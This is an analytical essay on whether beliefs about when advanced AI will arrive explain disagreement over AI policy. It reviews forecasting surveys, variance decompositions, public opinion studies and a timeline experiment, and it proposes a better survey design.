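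Lohn's alternative also has problems, which he acknowledges. People have had less practice at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability, and they would still be putting numbers on things that nobody knows. The results also depend heavily on how an analyst combines different experts. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they treat it as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or about 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. According to Lohn, the 2023 study team's later *Risk Analysis* article says that such alternatives to probability deserve more weight. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

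## Measuring how much each belief contributes

A variance decomposition is meant to show how much of a disagreement each belief accounts for, which the 2023 study could not do. No published decomposition seems to cover support for a governance proposal. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which decomposes forecasts of the US economy. Contrary to Cunningham, it concludes that economists' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

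### Five groups and three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers at US institutions, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers had invited nearly 4,900 experts, so those who answered may be unusual. The economists were younger and more European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. They usually report the company staff and the policy researchers together as "AI experts".

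Everyone read three scenarios describing what AI might be able to do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional by the end of 2030. The scenarios cover only capabilities, so one could come true even if hardly anyone used the technology.

| Scenario | Freelance programming | Writing | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person a day | Decent short stories | Can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | 38.6% |
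| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | Novels that a publisher would accept | Can load a dishwasher in any US home as fast as most people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | No human can outperform AI | Novels that could win a Pulitzer | Can do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world | 14.0% |

All the groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely. Superforecasters gave it an average probability of 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. Respondents then forecast the economy, first without assuming anything about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050, with growth averaged over the five years before. For comparison, growth had recently averaged 2.4% a year, 62.6% of adults were working or looking for work in January 2025, and the richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

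| Group | Growth | Growth if rapid | Adults in the labour force | In the labour force if rapid | Richest tenth's share of wealth | Share if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

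The median economist expects that if AI can outperform every freelance programmer by 2030, the economy will still grow more slowly in the late 2040s than it did from 1951 to 1973, when growth averaged about 4%. The effect on work is larger, and the researchers estimate that AI would leave about 10 million fewer Americans in the labour force in 2050. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

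The researchers suggest another possible reason: respondents relied too heavily on the historical data displayed prominently next to each question. Some participants thought the typical forecast was far too low. A superforecaster who took part wrote in *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* that they had expected to predict more impact than the average participant but were "still shocked" by the size of the disagreement.

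### Two forecasters and one gap

The researchers explain their method with two invented forecasters, A and B, who predict growth in 2030. For simplicity, the slow and moderate scenarios count as one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Expected growth if rapid | 8% | 6% |
| Expected growth if not | 2% | 2.4% |
| Expected growth overall | 4.4% | 2.76% |

The last row weights each growth forecast by its probability, which for A gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. The two forecasters are 1.64 percentage points apart, and we can ask how much of this gap comes from their different probabilities of rapid progress.

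If A adopted B's probability and kept her own views about growth, her forecast would fall by 1.8 points, to 2.6%. If B adopted A's probability, his forecast would rise by only 1.08 points, to 3.84%, because he thinks rapid progress would make less difference to growth. Neither calculation is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them. The average attributes 1.44 points, or 88% of the gap, to the scenario probabilities and the remaining 0.20 points to expected effects. The contribution from expected effects is small partly because A expects more growth than B if progress is rapid but less if it isn't, and these differences partly cancel.

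The researchers decomposed something else, the total variance, which includes each person's own uncertainty. They imagine drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's range of forecasts for the scenario. The variance of the results has four parts:

total variance = own uncertainty about the scenario + disagreement about the scenario + own uncertainty within a scenario + disagreement within a scenario

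A and B would each put a standard deviation of 0.9 points around their forecast for the rapid scenario and 0.6 points around the other. Their total variance is then about 6.05 (in squared percentage points), and it divides like this:

| Source | Share of total variance | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 77% |
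| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 23% |

The scenarios account for 89% of the total variance, but most of that comes from A and B each being unsure what will happen. Their disagreement about the scenario accounts for only 11%. The last column leaves out their own uncertainty to show what divides them. Its percentages still differ from the 88% and 12% calculated from the gap, because variances are built from squared differences, which can't cancel each other out.

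### What divides the economists

The researchers' results for economists are very different from this example. The effects columns cover everything that varies within a scenario, and the pace columns cover which scenario comes true.

| Outcome | Year | Own uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
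| Growth | 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation | 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation | 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Median household income | 2030 | 92.8% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Median household income | 2050 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unemployment | 2030 | 81.0% | 15.3% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Unemployment | 2050 | 73.7% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
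| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Richest tenth's share of wealth | 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Economists' own uncertainty makes up most of the variance in every row. The pace of AI progress never accounts for more than 4% of the disagreement that remains, and it accounts for less than 5% in the other groups. AI experts disagreed about effects most of all, and this disagreement made up 62% of their total variance for labour force participation in 2050.

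The economists do disagree about the pace of AI progress. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%. But they think it would raise growth in 2030 by only about a percentage point, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes a growth forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. Under the moderate scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.2% to 3.0%, a difference several times larger than that. In the invented example, A and B thought rapid progress would add 6 and 3.6 points to growth, so its probability affected their forecasts much more.

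Simpler comparisons are consistent with the decomposition. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability expected growth of 2.6% in 2030, and the rest expected 2.2%. Assuming the rapid scenario, the first group expected 3.3% and the second 3.5%. In February 2026, the Institute asked its standing panel a shorter version of the questions. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice as much as in the main survey, but the panel still expected growth of 2.5% in 2030, the same as in the main survey.

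This is strong evidence against Cunningham's claim, at least for economists like these. It is fairly good evidence for Cotra's, since she predicted that many people would accept very capable AI and still expect little to change.

### What the calculation counts as an effect

The researchers describe the disagreement within scenarios as disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI, but some of it has little to do with AI. For example, two economists who assume the same scenario may expect different growth because one of them expects a trade war. Most of the disagreement within scenarios also comes from the slow and moderate ones, where AI is less capable. Those two scenarios account for about two thirds of it for growth in 2030 and four fifths for labour force participation in 2050.

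The method also counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. The researchers asked for full ranges of forecasts only for the rapid scenario and for the economy overall, so they combined the slow and moderate scenarios. Yet economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was, with the middle half giving it a probability between 16.8% and 60%. A rough calculation from the published medians and quartiles suggests that separating the two scenarios would move about two percentage points of the variance in 2030 growth from effects to pace. Effects would then account for about 14% of the variance and pace for about 2%, so the conclusion would be the same.

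A more serious problem affects the forecasts for 2050, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Suppose one economist expects AGI in 2034 and another expects it in 2090. Both might think the moderate scenario most likely for 2030 but forecast very different labour markets for 2050. The calculation would count their whole disagreement as one about effects, when it is about timelines. This may be one reason disagreement about effects on labour force participation rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050, though people also tend to disagree more about distant years whatever the cause. The results for 2030 are therefore much better evidence about timelines than the results for 2050.

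The researchers acknowledge a similar problem within the scenarios. Of two people who both assume rapid progress, one may imagine a machine that barely meets the description and the other a machine that far exceeds it. They conclude from the respondents' written explanations that this had a limited effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

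The most extreme views also influence the results less than they might have. The researchers counted growth above 10% a year as 10%, although some of the AI experts forecast much more. They also dropped forecasts that couldn't be made consistent with one another, which removed up to about a fifth of the economists' forecasts on some questions.

### The wording of the scenario question

The scenarios come from the Institute's standing panel. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario, but the panel had actually estimated the percentage of its own members who would choose that scenario in 2030.

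titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, shows that these are different quantities. Someone might expect the panel to split evenly whatever happens, and someone else might expect a unanimous panel but give rapid progress a 50% chance. Both would answer 50%. Some panelists had probably misread the question as well, since it was over three pages long, and one superforecaster said he had.

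The Institute corrected its text after the criticism and said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. It defended asking people to forecast the panel's judgement because it can later score those forecasts for accuracy, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. titotal agreed that the rest of the report was not in question, but would have asked people directly for their own probability and added a separate question that could be scored.

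The economic survey used better wording. It asked how likely each scenario was to be the most common choice among a future expert panel. But the answer still depends partly on how reliable a person thinks the panel is. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it didn't. That person should answer 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

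This affects the decomposition because doubts about the panel push people's answers closer together. If everyone thought the panel was as reliable as in this example, two people whose real beliefs were 30 points apart would give answers only 21 points apart. Correcting for that would raise the share of variance due to disagreement about pace from 0.3% to roughly 0.6%, which is still very little. Respondents were also told that experts on the standing panel expected 22.3% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which may have pulled their answers closer together too.

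The commenter who first noticed the panel's reporting error also objected that even the "slow" scenario is fast. In that scenario, robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus users expect a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. The commenter gave AI less than a 0.1% chance of having the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030. That seems far too low for the scenario's less demanding parts, such as writing a good literature review, but the objection also applies to the decomposition. Someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects exactly the slow scenario would both choose "slow". If they then forecast different growth, the calculation attributes the difference to effects.

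### Support for six policies

The researchers also asked whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. The table shows the percentage of each group who said the country should adopt the policy, either as proposed or with minor changes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers in jobs at high risk of automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
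| More generous unemployment insurance for them | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI, at about $120 billion a year | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

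Only the Manhattan Project and the electricity tax are governance proposals in the sense of shaping how AI is developed. The others help people cope with its effects. The survey didn't cover audits, licensing or a pause.

Differences in forecasts can't explain much of the disagreement between groups. The public was four times as likely as economists to support a job guarantee, although both expected nearly the same growth and similar labour force participation in 2030. Economists and superforecasters gave identical growth forecasts for 2030 and 2050, but 56% of economists wanted the Manhattan Project, compared with 21% of superforecasters.

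Beliefs about what a policy would achieve don't explain support very well either. Economists thought the job guarantee would raise labour force participation more than any other policy, yet they liked it least. They thought better unemployment insurance would do nothing for growth or participation, but 62% supported it, some because they thought it would make society more stable. Support for these policies partly reflects judgements about what governments should provide and how well they would run a programme.

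The published results don't show whether a person's support for the policies depends on how fast they expect AI to progress. The researchers compared only the economic forecasts of people with different beliefs about the rapid scenario, and they didn't tell anyone to assume a scenario when asking about policy support. Their data could answer part of the question, because the same people estimated the probability of rapid progress and gave their views on the policies.

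The scenario might matter to some respondents, because several economists doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid automation, and some respondents thought a basic income would become inevitable. The researchers could have tested this by asking for people's support a second time, assuming the rapid scenario.

### From growth to an audit law

The same arithmetic applies to a governance proposal. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose someone estimates how much an audit law would achieve by multiplying three beliefs: the chance that AGI arrives early, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the proportion of that risk the law would remove.

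| | First adviser | Second adviser | Ratio | Share of the gap (logarithms) | Share of the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 11% | 20% |
| Chance of harm | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 | 72% | 52% |
| Effectiveness of the law | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 17% | 28% |
| Benefit (all three multiplied) | 3% | 0.005% | 600 | 100% | 100% |

The first adviser thinks the law would lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, 600 times the reduction the second adviser expects. This gap is the product of the ratios between their beliefs (2 × 100 × 3 = 600). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which lets us calculate each belief's share. The logarithm of 2, the ratio for timing, is 11% of the logarithm of 600, so timing accounts for 11% of the gap on this scale. Harm accounts for 72%, so these two advisers should spend most of their time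 discussing how dangerous AI is.

The last column measures the gap in percentage points instead. As with A and B, the result depends on which belief we change first, so the column averages over all six possible orders. Harm still contributes the most, but timing's share nearly doubles. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.005% to 0.01% counts as much as a rise from 1.5% to 3%, though a legislator might reasonably care much more about the second. If a study reports only one of these scales, its answer depends partly on which one it uses.

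### When support is yes or no

The shares are even harder to interpret when the advisers vote, because a vote depends on whether the benefit exceeds the cost. If both advisers would accept the law's costs for a cut in risk of at least 0.4 points, the first votes yes and the second votes no. Either adviser would switch votes if they adopted the other's view of harm, but not if they adopted the other's view of timing or effectiveness, so harm is the only crux.

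If the law were more expensive and the advisers wanted a cut of at least 2 points, the first adviser would still vote yes, but only just. Adopting the second adviser's view on timing would lower her estimate to 1.5 points and change her vote, even though timing makes up only 11% of the gap on the logarithmic scale. Adopting his view on either of the other two beliefs would also change her vote. The second adviser would vote yes only if he changed his mind about all three. Timing is therefore a crux for her but not for him, and no single percentage can describe its importance to both of them.

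It is also hard to measure each belief's contribution across a whole population, because beliefs tend to be correlated. Suppose that, on the logarithmic scale, voters' views on timing and harm each have a variance of 1, the correlation between them is 0.6, and everyone agrees about effectiveness. The total variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. The last 1.2 arises because people who expect AGI early also tend to expect more harm, so it can't be attributed to either belief alone. Timing's share of the total is 31% if we assign it none of this 1.2, 50% if we assign it half, and 69% if we assign it all.

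How to divide the shared part depends on why the beliefs go together. Some people may expect harm because they think AGI is coming soon and researchers will have little time to make it safe. If they came to expect AGI later, they would also worry less, so some of the effect of expecting harm should be attributed to beliefs about timing. Others may have picked up both beliefs from the same friends or newsletters, in which case changing one might not change the other. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases.

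### The survey that would measure it

A better survey would ask about at least two specific proposals, such as a two-year pause and a federal law requiring outside audits of frontier models before release. The audit question should specify who pays for the audit and whether failing it blocks the release.

Respondents would then give their own probability that a named milestone arrives by each of several dates, including some well after 2030. They would also say how likely a catastrophe is if the milestone comes early and if it comes late. For the law, they would estimate how long it would take to come into force, how much of the risk it would remove, and what it would cost. The survey would need a separate question about values, such as how much delay in new medicines respondents would accept for a given cut in risk. Any question about what a panel will say should also be separate, as titotal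 recommends, to keep people's own beliefs apart from their opinion of other experts.

The survey should measure support on a scale as well as by a vote, for instance by asking for the highest cost at which someone would still back the law. The scale would distinguish people who are nearly undecided from those who would vote the same way after any realistic change in their forecast.

Researchers should also ask respondents how they would vote if they held different beliefs. The questions should cover all eight combinations of whether AI arrives early or late, whether the danger is high or low, and whether the agency is competent or incompetent. This would show whether timing matters only when people also think the danger is high, which separate questions about each belief would miss. People may predict their own reactions badly, so researchers could also give randomly chosen respondents real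 evidence about one of the beliefs and see whether their support changes.

A few dozen people per group would not be enough, because the estimates would be imprecise and a handful of unusual respondents could change them. The sample should also include people who take part in the policy fights, such as legislators' staff and company lobbyists, because they may differ over beliefs that academic economists agree on. The results should give a range for each belief's share, from the lowest to the highest that the different ways of dividing the shared part allow. If timing's range ran from 5% to 15%, timelines could fairly be called a minor source of disagreement about that law in that group. A range from 20% to 70% would leave the question unsettled, even if both figures were precise.

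## Surveys and experiments on timelines and policy support

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon, of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, of Syracuse University, tested whether timelines change people's policy views in an experiment with 2,440 US adults. They randomly assigned participants different dates for the arrival of AI, then asked what governments should do. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for the policies tested.

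### Telling people a date

Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group read nothing about dates. Menon and Zhang called the technology "transformative AI", but the texts covered only jobs, a much narrower change than one on the scale of the industrial revolution.

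Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing their jobs. They also rated several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, money for retraining and more funding for AI research.

When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, those participants were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth group, but no more supportive of the policies. Taken separately, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' guess that people found 2060 more believable. It's also possible that the 2060 text worked no better than the others, since one effect can just reach statistical significance while a slightly smaller one just misses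 it. (The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with the abstract.)

UC Merced describes the effects as slight or modest without giving numbers, but the experiment's size allows a rough estimate of what it could detect. If the four groups were equal, each would have 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 5.6 percentage points either way. If the 2026 text had raised support for retraining from 50% to 54%, the researchers would probably have missed it. On a rating scale, the interval would extend about 0.11 standard deviations either way. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the texts, but it can't exclude a small one.

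### Did anyone believe the date?

A text like this can change policy support through timelines only if it changes when people expect AI to arrive and that expectation changes what they want from government. The texts seem to have failed at the first step. Participants who read them predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but UC Merced reports that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

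This makes the experiment a weak test of whether timelines matter. If the dates people read barely changed their expectations, finding no change in policy support is little evidence that timelines don't affect it. Suppose that expecting AI ten years earlier would make people 8 points more likely to support a policy, which would be a large effect. If reading "2026" instead of "2060" moves the average expectation by only one year, support rises by 0.8 points. The experiment would need about 120,000 participants to reduce its margin of error to 0.8 points.

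The result is more useful to campaigners. Menon and Zhang conclude that making a technological threat feel more immediate may not win public support for regulation or safety nets, and their experiment supports this fairly well for short texts. They acknowledge that they did not test other influences, such as whether people find expert forecasts credible, and someone who read in March 2024 that AI would be replacing nurses by 2026 had good reason to doubt it.

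Even participants who believed the date might have reacted to it in opposite ways. Someone who expects AI to take over office work in two years may want retraining to start immediately, or may think two years is too little time to retrain anyone. If both reactions were common, average support would hardly change even though the date mattered to many people.

The choice of policies also limits what the experiment can show about AI governance. Limits on automation would restrict how firms use AI, so they count as a governance proposal, but retraining and a basic income do not. Menon and Zhang did not ask about audits, licences or a pause in frontier development, the main measures at issue in the argument over timelines.

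### What predicts support for slowing AI

Other researchers have asked the public about slowing or banning advanced AI, but have not asked when people expect such AI to arrive. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, whose sample was designed to match the census on age, education, income and other characteristics. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 7.

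The researchers averaged responses to three statements to measure support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. They averaged responses to another three to measure support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. To measure perceived risk, they averaged responses to four statements, namely that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.

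The table shows how much support rises, in standard deviations, when a predictor is one standard deviation higher and everything else in the model stays the same. The model also includes age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
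| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |

Perceived risk is clearly the best predictor here, though how much variance it explains depends on how one counts its overlap with the other predictors. Its simple correlation with support for slowing AI is 0.60, so on its own it explains 36% of the variance. Added to the model after trust and the personal characteristics, it explains only another 18 percentage points. For bans, the figures are 41% and 26 points.

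The result for trust in government is less robust. The measure averages three questions, two of which are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI and can enforce the rules effectively. It therefore partly measures belief in governments' capacity, and its positive coefficient is some evidence that people who think governments are capable are more willing to let them slow AI down. But when Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Before adjustment for other variables, people who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI and the companies that make it, and the relationship turns positive only when the model holds trust in AI and in those companies constant.

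The survey's statements about harm are the closest it comes to measuring beliefs about timing. Average agreement was 4.39 for harm to oneself, 4.94 for harm to people in the United States and 5.07 for harm to future generations. Many respondents may have thought the danger was some way off, but "future generations" also covers far more people than "me personally", so the difference could have nothing to do with timing.

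Timelines could also matter without appearing in the table, because any worry that comes from expecting AI soon would be included in the model's estimate for perceived risk. Adding a question about dates would help, but a small coefficient for timelines still would not show that timelines matter little, because holding perceived risk constant removes any effect they have through it.

### Rules in general and rules in particular

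Fear of AI predicted support for regulation much less well in Germany, probably because the question was so general. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, carried out in June 2023 for the federal government's press office. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI, which left little disagreement to explain.

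The researchers fitted a *Bayesian network*, a diagram showing which answers help predict others. An algorithm searched for the diagram that best fitted the answers without too many links. The researchers ran the algorithm on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results, which reduces the influence of a few unusual respondents on the links. The variables covered interest in AI, news exposure, hopes and fears, voting intentions and personal characteristics, but not AI timelines.

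People's opinion of the EU's planned AI law, which they could call too strict, appropriate or not strict enough, accounted for 32.9% of the variation in support, more than any other variable. Voting intention accounted for 13.4%, media exposure for 12.3%, and fear that AI will become uncontrollable for only 0.4%.

The ranking is plausible and safer to rely on than the percentages attached to it, which are hard to reconcile with the other published results. Support was 93.4% among people who thought the EU law not strict enough, 92.2% among those who thought it appropriate, 87.6% among those who didn't know and 72.9% among those who thought it too strict. Only 11% thought it too strict. On a simple calculation from these percentages, opinion of the EU law accounts for about 4.5% of the variation in support, and media exposure for under 2%.

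The leading predictor is close to a restatement of the question, since someone who thinks a law is too strict is less likely to want legal requirements. Only 23% had heard of the EU law, so few people can have had a settled opinion of it.

Fear did predict how strict people wanted the rules to be. Of those who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU law was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. This finding is more consistent with the American result than it appears from the 0.4% figure. Nearly everyone accepts some rules, and beliefs about danger seem to divide people more over how strict the rules should be than over whether to have them.

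A larger study from December 2025, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a *conjoint experiment*, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for AI rules whose features varied at random. The features were whether the rules aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

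A safety objective raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. This figure understates the preference for safety when it competes directly with innovation, because both proposals had the same objective in about 43% of pairs. In the other pairs, people must have chosen safety roughly 60% of the time. The preference was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant.

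Random assignment shows that the objective affected people's choices, but not why some people cared more about safety than others. Those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly, but Lundgren and Tallberg measured these beliefs without trying to change them. They also asked about knowledge of AI, ideology, and trust in governments and technology firms, but not about when people expected any AI milestone.

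They separately asked whether AI requires regulation. People who saw it as a high risk agreed more, as did older, richer and better-educated people and those who knew more about AI. Adults aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher on the seven-point scale than those under 35, holding other characteristics constant. Trust in government made no significant difference, although it had predicted support for slowing AI in the American survey. Both findings can be right, since a person may think AI needs rules without trusting the government to slow it down. Perceived risk is a more consistent predictor than trust, but it is unknown whether it predicts better than timelines, because nobody measured both.

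### An hour of argument at Harvard

Reading a paragraph with a date in it had little effect on when people expected automation, but a longer discussion can change how dangerous they think AI is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and questions he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

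About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it "largely unimpeded". The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The changes depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

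| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that experts in general become less worried. But the decline across the other groups is fairly clear. Before the event, people's familiarity was not significantly related to their estimates. Afterwards, the more familiar people gave lower estimates, because the newcomers had raised theirs.

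The event had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the real average change was smaller than the surveys measured. Everyone had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, so they were not typical of the public.

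Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. No other question in the survey came closer to policy, but a person can consider extinction risk a global priority and still oppose a pause. Kestin and Soares didn't ask audience members when they expected dangerous AI, so the results can't show whether arguments about timing would have had as much effect as arguments about danger.

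### Asking the specialists

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, came closer to asking the same people about both their beliefs about AI and the policies they support. In October and November 2022, the think tank wrote to 229 people it believed knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work motivated mainly by AI's effects on the long-run future, and 107 (47%) replied.

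Respondents gave a date for transformative AI and an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan they would propose for getting humanity safely through the development of transformative AI. Then they said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 *intermediate goals*, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI accident" but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities gives an example from global health, developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. It shares the survey results only with people who request them.

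The design is useful because the same people gave their timelines, risk estimates, strategies and policy goals. A researcher could check whether people with short timelines prefer different goals, and whether that difference remains among people who estimate the same risk. If two people expect transformative AI in 2035 and put the risk at 20% but prefer different goals, their strategies may explain why. None of the public surveys allows these comparisons.

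With 53 goals, though, about three correlations would be expected to pass the usual test of significance by chance, even if timelines had nothing to do with any of the goals. With 107 people, a correlation would have to be above about 0.3 to remain convincing after allowing for the number of tests. A researcher could reduce the problem by grouping similar goals or by predicting in advance which ones should depend on timelines.

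The choice of respondents is a more serious limitation. Nearly all of them presumably wanted to reduce extreme risks from AI, and they were judging how to allocate funding, not which laws to pass. The sample probably included few people who oppose AI safety laws altogether, so it would be weak evidence about what separates them from supporters. The answers are also four years old, and the respondents' timelines may have changed a great deal since.

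### From the public to experts and officials

The public results may not apply to specialists or officials, who know more and make different decisions. In the Harvard study, newcomers' estimates moved four times as far as those of people who had already heard a great deal about the subject, so an experiment on the public may exaggerate how easily evidence would change a specialist's mind.

For timelines, the error could also go the other way. Menon and Zhang's participants may have ignored a date because they had never thought about how long laws take. The same date might lead a legislator's aide, who knows that a law takes six years to come into force, to abandon one bill for another. The null result is thus compatible with timelines mattering a great deal to the aide.

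The groups also start from different opinions, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked about a job guarantee. In the seven-country study, Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over company rule-making was 8.6 points stronger. Few of these people can have been AI experts or officials, but the comparison shows that answers can vary with education and position even when the questions are the same.

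Samples that sound similar can also give very different results. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed with the statement about extinction as a global priority, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. In a 2023 poll of US voters, 70% agreed. Changes in opinion over time may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from who chose to answer.

Officials also have to deal with the consequences of their choices. A survey respondent can support a ban on large data centres without deciding who would inspect them or what to tell a town that was counting on the jobs. A minister has to answer these questions, so she may oppose the bill even if she shares the respondent's fears. Voters may also punish her for ignoring public opinion, so her vote can depend on their beliefs as well as her own.

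Even within a single group, a correlation doesn't show which belief came first. In the American survey, people who thought AI was dangerous wanted to slow it down. The fear may have led to the policy view, but some people may have disliked technology companies first and later accepted claims about danger that gave them a reason to restrict those companies. Bullock and colleagues say their data can't establish causation. The arrows in the German network can't establish causation either, because Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions before running the algorithm, such as views about AI influencing voting intentions.

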